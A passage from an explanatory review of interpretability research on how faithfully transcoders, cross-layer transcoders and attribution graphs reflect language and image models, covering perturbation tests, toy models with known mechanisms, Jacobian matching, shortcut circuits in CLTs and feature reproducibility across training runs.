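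This explanation doesn't account for the errors in direction. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level, with good predictions a few layers downstream and much worse ones further on. A case study can succeed at that level because making "Austin" less likely only requires getting the part of the change that affects "Austin" right, whereas cosine similarity counts every direction in the stream. Constrained patching also holds the MLPs in place until the end of the range, so the two models may have only a few layers left in which to diverge.

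The case studies and the layer-by-layer test are therefore compatible. Together they provide stronger evidence for the main branches of a graph than for its details, and for short chains than for long ones.

### A similar test on image generators

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied circuit tracing to text-to-image models. They trained per-layer transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which processes image and text in separate streams, and built graphs for 86 target features. For each graph, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. They repeated the test on two other image models.

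| Model and targets | Graphs | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, language model | 20 | 0.72 (mean) |
| FLUX.1 schnell, image features | 51 | 0.69 (median) |
| FLUX.1 schnell, text features | 35 | 0.56 (median) |
| FLUX.1 dev, image features | 80 | 0.64 (median) |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.57 (median) |

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on image features and describe their result as comparable to the 0.72. Their test is harder in one respect, because they ablated each feature at a single layer and let the rest of the original model run, so later MLPs could respond immediately and attention could shift. The correlations were still fairly high, which suggests that the 0.72 isn't just a product of constrained patching. But direct effects help raise the correlations here too, and this test also ignores signs.

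The individual predictions are rough, and pairs with similar predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The 86 targets came from the case studies, so they aren't an independent sample, although nobody hand-picked the pairs within each graph.

Mazur and colleagues also ran a control that Anthropic's case studies lack. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 schnell tends to draw a red one. To correct such errors, they suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, chosen either from the attribution graph or by how often they were active alongside "red". Suppressing the features from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for the features chosen by co-activation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But it destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%.

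Features chosen without any graph changed the colour almost as well as those chosen with one, so the change in colour alone is little evidence for the paths the graph shows. The smaller amount of damage from the features chosen with the graph is better evidence, since it depends on which features the researchers chose.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Researchers can remove a component in more than one way, and their choice can determine whether an explanation looks faithful. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this for circuits, the parts of a model that researchers believe perform a given task. Their post of the same name reports that two well-known circuits, when tested more precisely, are much less faithful than earlier work had found.

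Suppose a component encodes both that a sentence contains a name and which name it is. Setting the component to zero removes both facts. Replacing it with its average over many sentences containing names removes the identity of the name but leaves the information that a name is present. A circuit that only identifies the name could therefore pass a test that uses the average and fail one that uses zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform, so there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts.

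Freezing attention is another such choice. Attention weights for a token always sum to 1, so when a model loses one source of information, it can shift weight to others. *GIM* (2025) shows that when several tokens carry similar information, this shift means that removing one attention score has little effect, so the test understates how much that score contributed. Constrained patching prevents this compensation. A feature may therefore have a large effect with attention frozen and a small one when the model runs freely, and both measurements would be correct, since only the second includes compensation.

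## Toy models with known mechanisms, and comparisons between replacements

Perturbation experiments compare a replacement model with an original whose mechanism nobody knows. In a toy model, researchers choose the mechanism, so they can check directly whether a transcoder learns it.

### A feature that memorises one data point

The layer in Olah's toy model computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number:

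$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the layer's own neurons.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

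$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature is active only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. On $p$ they add up to 3, so the activation is 1 and the feature correctly outputs $p$. But the original layer doesn't treat $p$ differently from any other input.

Memorising $p$ can lower the sparsity penalty because it takes one active feature, whereas the layer's own method takes three, one for each 1 in $p$. This only works if the three ordinary features stay off on $p$, and Olah found that training had rotated them to do so. The feature for the first number might become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$, which is zero on $p$ but still equals $x_1$ when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero and $x_1$ is positive. It gives wrong answers when several of the three numbers are nonzero, so the transcoder loses some accuracy on ordinary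 inputs in exchange for sparsity on $p$. Whether the transcoder memorised $p$ depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the penalty's strength.

Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, that a language model's transcoder could memorise. But language models also memorise text, and a transcoder feature that reflects this is faithful. Finding a memorising feature in a language model's transcoder therefore doesn't show whether the model has one too.

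### Matching the Jacobian

On $p$, the memorising feature gives the right output for the wrong reason, and the Jacobian reveals this. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only the first output. The memorising feature raises the first three outputs together, because it responds to the sum. For these three numbers, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

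Olah added a training penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices, a method he calls Jacobian matching. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive for a large layer, so he compares them along random directions $v$:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2 \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \right\|^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between entries. On the right, each product with $v$ is the change in output when the input moves slightly in the direction of $v$, and calculating it takes little compute. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly rotated.

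Olah doesn't think this is the ideal solution, partly because a transcoder could exploit it. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but its weights still change the Jacobian. Using tanh in the penalty helps, because the penalty then comes closer to counting active features.

Superposition is a deeper problem because it may make a perfect Jacobian match undesirable. Suppose a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts. When only that concept is present, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for it and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce the small components too, even though they are interference.

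### A CLT that skips a step

Olah's transcoder goes wrong inside one layer. A CLT can also go wrong between layers, as Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed with a network of two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

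$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only when both XORs are true.

Lange and colleagues trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT kept the two steps, and its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first layer contained a lookup table of eight features. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct outputs for both layers. The other four detected that one of the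 XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs.

The CLT is right on all 16 combinations of true and false inputs, so testing them can't expose the shortcut, but changing a value between the layers can. When a and c are true and b and d are false, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If we set $e$ to 0 before the second layer reads it, the original's $i$ falls to $\text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT's $i$ stays at 1, because no second-layer feature reads $e$. Jacobian matching should also detect the shortcut, since the original's second layer responds to small changes in $e$ and the CLT's second layer doesn't respond to anything.

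With only 16 inputs, a lookup table is easy to learn. A table with one feature for each true case needs 4 features for two XORs. For ten XORs it needs 1,024, while the step-by-step method would need 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that larger problems may require a CLT to keep the intermediate steps. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist. A CLT with enough features can therefore use a large table with little penalty, and Anthropic's CLTs have millions of features.

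### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

The usual penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. With an activation of 1, a feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a penalty of 3, while nine features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 9. The advantage of writing to many layers is even larger in TopK CLTs, which fix the number of active features instead of penalising them, because writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

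Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9. They hadn't tested this, but a researcher who had tried it while training CLTs for Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

The tanh in the penalty may explain why. The table below lists the penalties for writing to four layers, without the overall coefficient $\lambda$ and assuming that the summed lengths go inside the tanh. The first column is the quantity inside the tanh for a feature that writes to a single layer.

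| Inside the tanh, one layer | One feature, usual penalty | One feature, lengths summed | Four separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (weakly active) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 (strongly active) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.86 |

Summing the lengths removes nearly all of the discount for a weakly active feature but changes almost nothing for a strongly active one, where tanh has already levelled off. The $\sqrt{N}$ argument is therefore only part of the explanation, and a fix would also have to account for the tanh.

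Lange and colleagues propose other changes, also untested. Limiting each CLT feature to the next five layers or so would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training. Training could also penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, though this might force features into layers that do very little. It could also reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons.

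### Looking for shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take shortcuts in real language models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

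They found a similar contrast in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. All layers contributed comparably to the output in the PLT graphs, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs. This comparison is less controlled because the CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups.

Neither result shows that the CLTs are unfaithful. If a model repeats the same feature through many layers, a CLT that correctly merges the copies will also have more active features in the early layers. To tell a faithful CLT from an unfaithful one, we need to know what the later layers are doing. Lange and colleagues looked at one case in detail.

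The MIT licence, which is very common in software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the PLT graph for "sell", two groups of late-layer features combine. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This graph suggests that Gemma uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its main features connect mostly to features in the first two layers that either identify particular tokens or are active on everything. This suggests that Gemma simply memorised the text.

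Lange and colleagues found the verb-list features active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering the features in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" in the licence and produced similar changes in a made-up licence. This is good evidence that the features affect verb forms in Gemma, and it counts against the CLT's account. It is weaker evidence that Gemma needs them to complete the real licence, since a model that had memorised the phrase could still respond to steering. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT's account may be right and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the PLT.

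### When merging steps is reasonable

Anthropic designed CLTs to merge repeated steps, such as the chain of Copenhagen features, which helps shorten the paths in their graphs. Ameisen and colleagues see this as making paths easier to trace as well as easier to read. A PLT needs a separate feature for every link in a chain, and if it fails to learn one, researchers can't trace the path any further back. A CLT with a single feature for the whole chain avoids this problem, and researchers don't have to work out afterwards which features are duplicates.

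This works well for the chain of Copenhagen features, if each layer only strengthens the same signal. The link from Copenhagen to Denmark is different, because a later layer turns one concept into another. Lange and colleagues similarly treat layers that add to the same direction as computing one feature together, and a layer that reads one direction and writes a different one as performing a separate step. They suggest testing this by blocking what one layer passes to the next. If the behaviour survives, merging the layers was reasonable, and if it breaks, the CLT has removed a real step. On the capitals prompt, this test could show whether the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the original model.

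If CLTs often skipped steps that PLTs keep, we would expect them to do worse than PLTs when researchers perturb the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer test on PLTs too, and the direction of the changes matched the original model about as well as it did with CLTs. The PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs the errors then built up slightly faster. This is some evidence against widespread shortcuts in the 18-layer model. However, an average over many perturbations could easily hide a missing step on a particular prompt, and PLTs may have different faults.

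### Jacobian alignment in real models

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness in the 18-layer model by the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, treating each Jacobian as one long list of numbers. The two small matrices from Olah's example would score 0.58. In the 18-layer model, the score fell as transcoders got larger, which fits Anthropic's finding that larger CLTs did slightly worse under perturbation.

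Part of the problem is built into transcoders, because each active feature responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to at most 50 independent directions. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore tried replacing features with transforms. When a transform is active, it applies a whole matrix to the input instead of adding a fixed vector. Transforms had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders at the same L0, but they are harder to interpret, and the work is preliminary.

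Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment in open models and found a score of about 0.3 for a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B. The features that closely copy a single neuron scored about 0.3 on their own, while the rest scored only about 0.05. Olah's point about superposition is a reason not to expect a score of 1, but it doesn't explain a score as low as 0.05, because a feature that captured a real concept spread over many neurons should match one of the large components of the Jacobian.

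In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than using a transcoder, across six transcoders. Neurons have a built-in advantage on this test because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so keeping some neurons keeps some of the exact terms.

The test covers only very small changes to the input. A JumpReLU feature has its largest effect when it crosses its threshold and switches on, and the Jacobian doesn't include that jump. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test faithfulness with larger interventions, but they did ablate features in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the contributions of features that copy known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This shows that those features matter, but it doesn't rule out a role for other features.

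They also give an example of a useful feature that isn't a copy. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none is specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A transcoder learned features that are active only on "red", and their decoder vectors are close to combinations of four neurons.

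Shabalin and Piotrowski also interpret a preliminary result as a sign that cross-layer connections in CLTs are unfaithful. In two open CLTs, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron in the layer where they read. But if several layers of the original model compute a feature together, we wouldn't expect it to resemble a single neuron in one of them, so a CLT that works as intended could also produce this result.

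### Do transcoders find the same features twice?

If a transcoder feature corresponds to something in the original model, a second transcoder trained from a different random starting point should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, counting a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in each TopK transcoder | Shared | Copy a neuron | Both |
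|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Over 90% of the neuron-copying features reappeared at both sizes. Of the other features, about 9% reappeared in the smaller transcoders and about 1% in the larger ones. The larger transcoders were 30 times the size of the smaller ones but had only slightly more than twice as many shared features.

In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, neuron copies make up at most about a fifth of the shared features, compared with most of them in the 32,000-feature TopK transcoders and just under half in the 1-million-feature ones. The JumpReLU result matters more here because Anthropic's CLTs use JumpReLU. About 67,000 features were shared and only 13,000 copied a neuron, so at least 54,000 reappeared without being copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features represent.

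A feature that appears in one transcoder but not another may still be useful, since there may be several good ways to divide up the same computation. But if two transcoders divide it up differently, a graph built from either one can't be the only correct account of the model's steps.

### Recovering known units in a language model

Researchers can also make a language model whose units are easier to identify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at once, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with similar performance.

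They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and checked how closely each recovered the vectors that the neurons write. For each neuron, they took the cosine similarity between its vector and the closest learned feature. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, while random vectors would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower. The transcoder did better in every variation they tried, including different sparsity levels.

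This is good evidence that transcoders are better than autoencoders at finding a layer's real units. Korznikov and colleagues think transcoders do better because they have to reproduce what the layer does to its input, while an autoencoder only has to represent the layer's output.

The result also shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has recovered the MLP's neurons. The transcoder had the same size, sparsity and basic design as the MLP it was copying, so a perfect copy was possible. Its error was only 1%, yet its features still differed noticeably from the real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a structurally identical copy of an MLP from Gemma 3 4B to imitate the original. The copy left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

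The task is harder for transcoders in large models, because they don't share the MLP's design and researchers can't check the results against a known mechanism. The Sparse Transformer test also covers only one layer, so it can't show whether a CLT would skip steps between layers.
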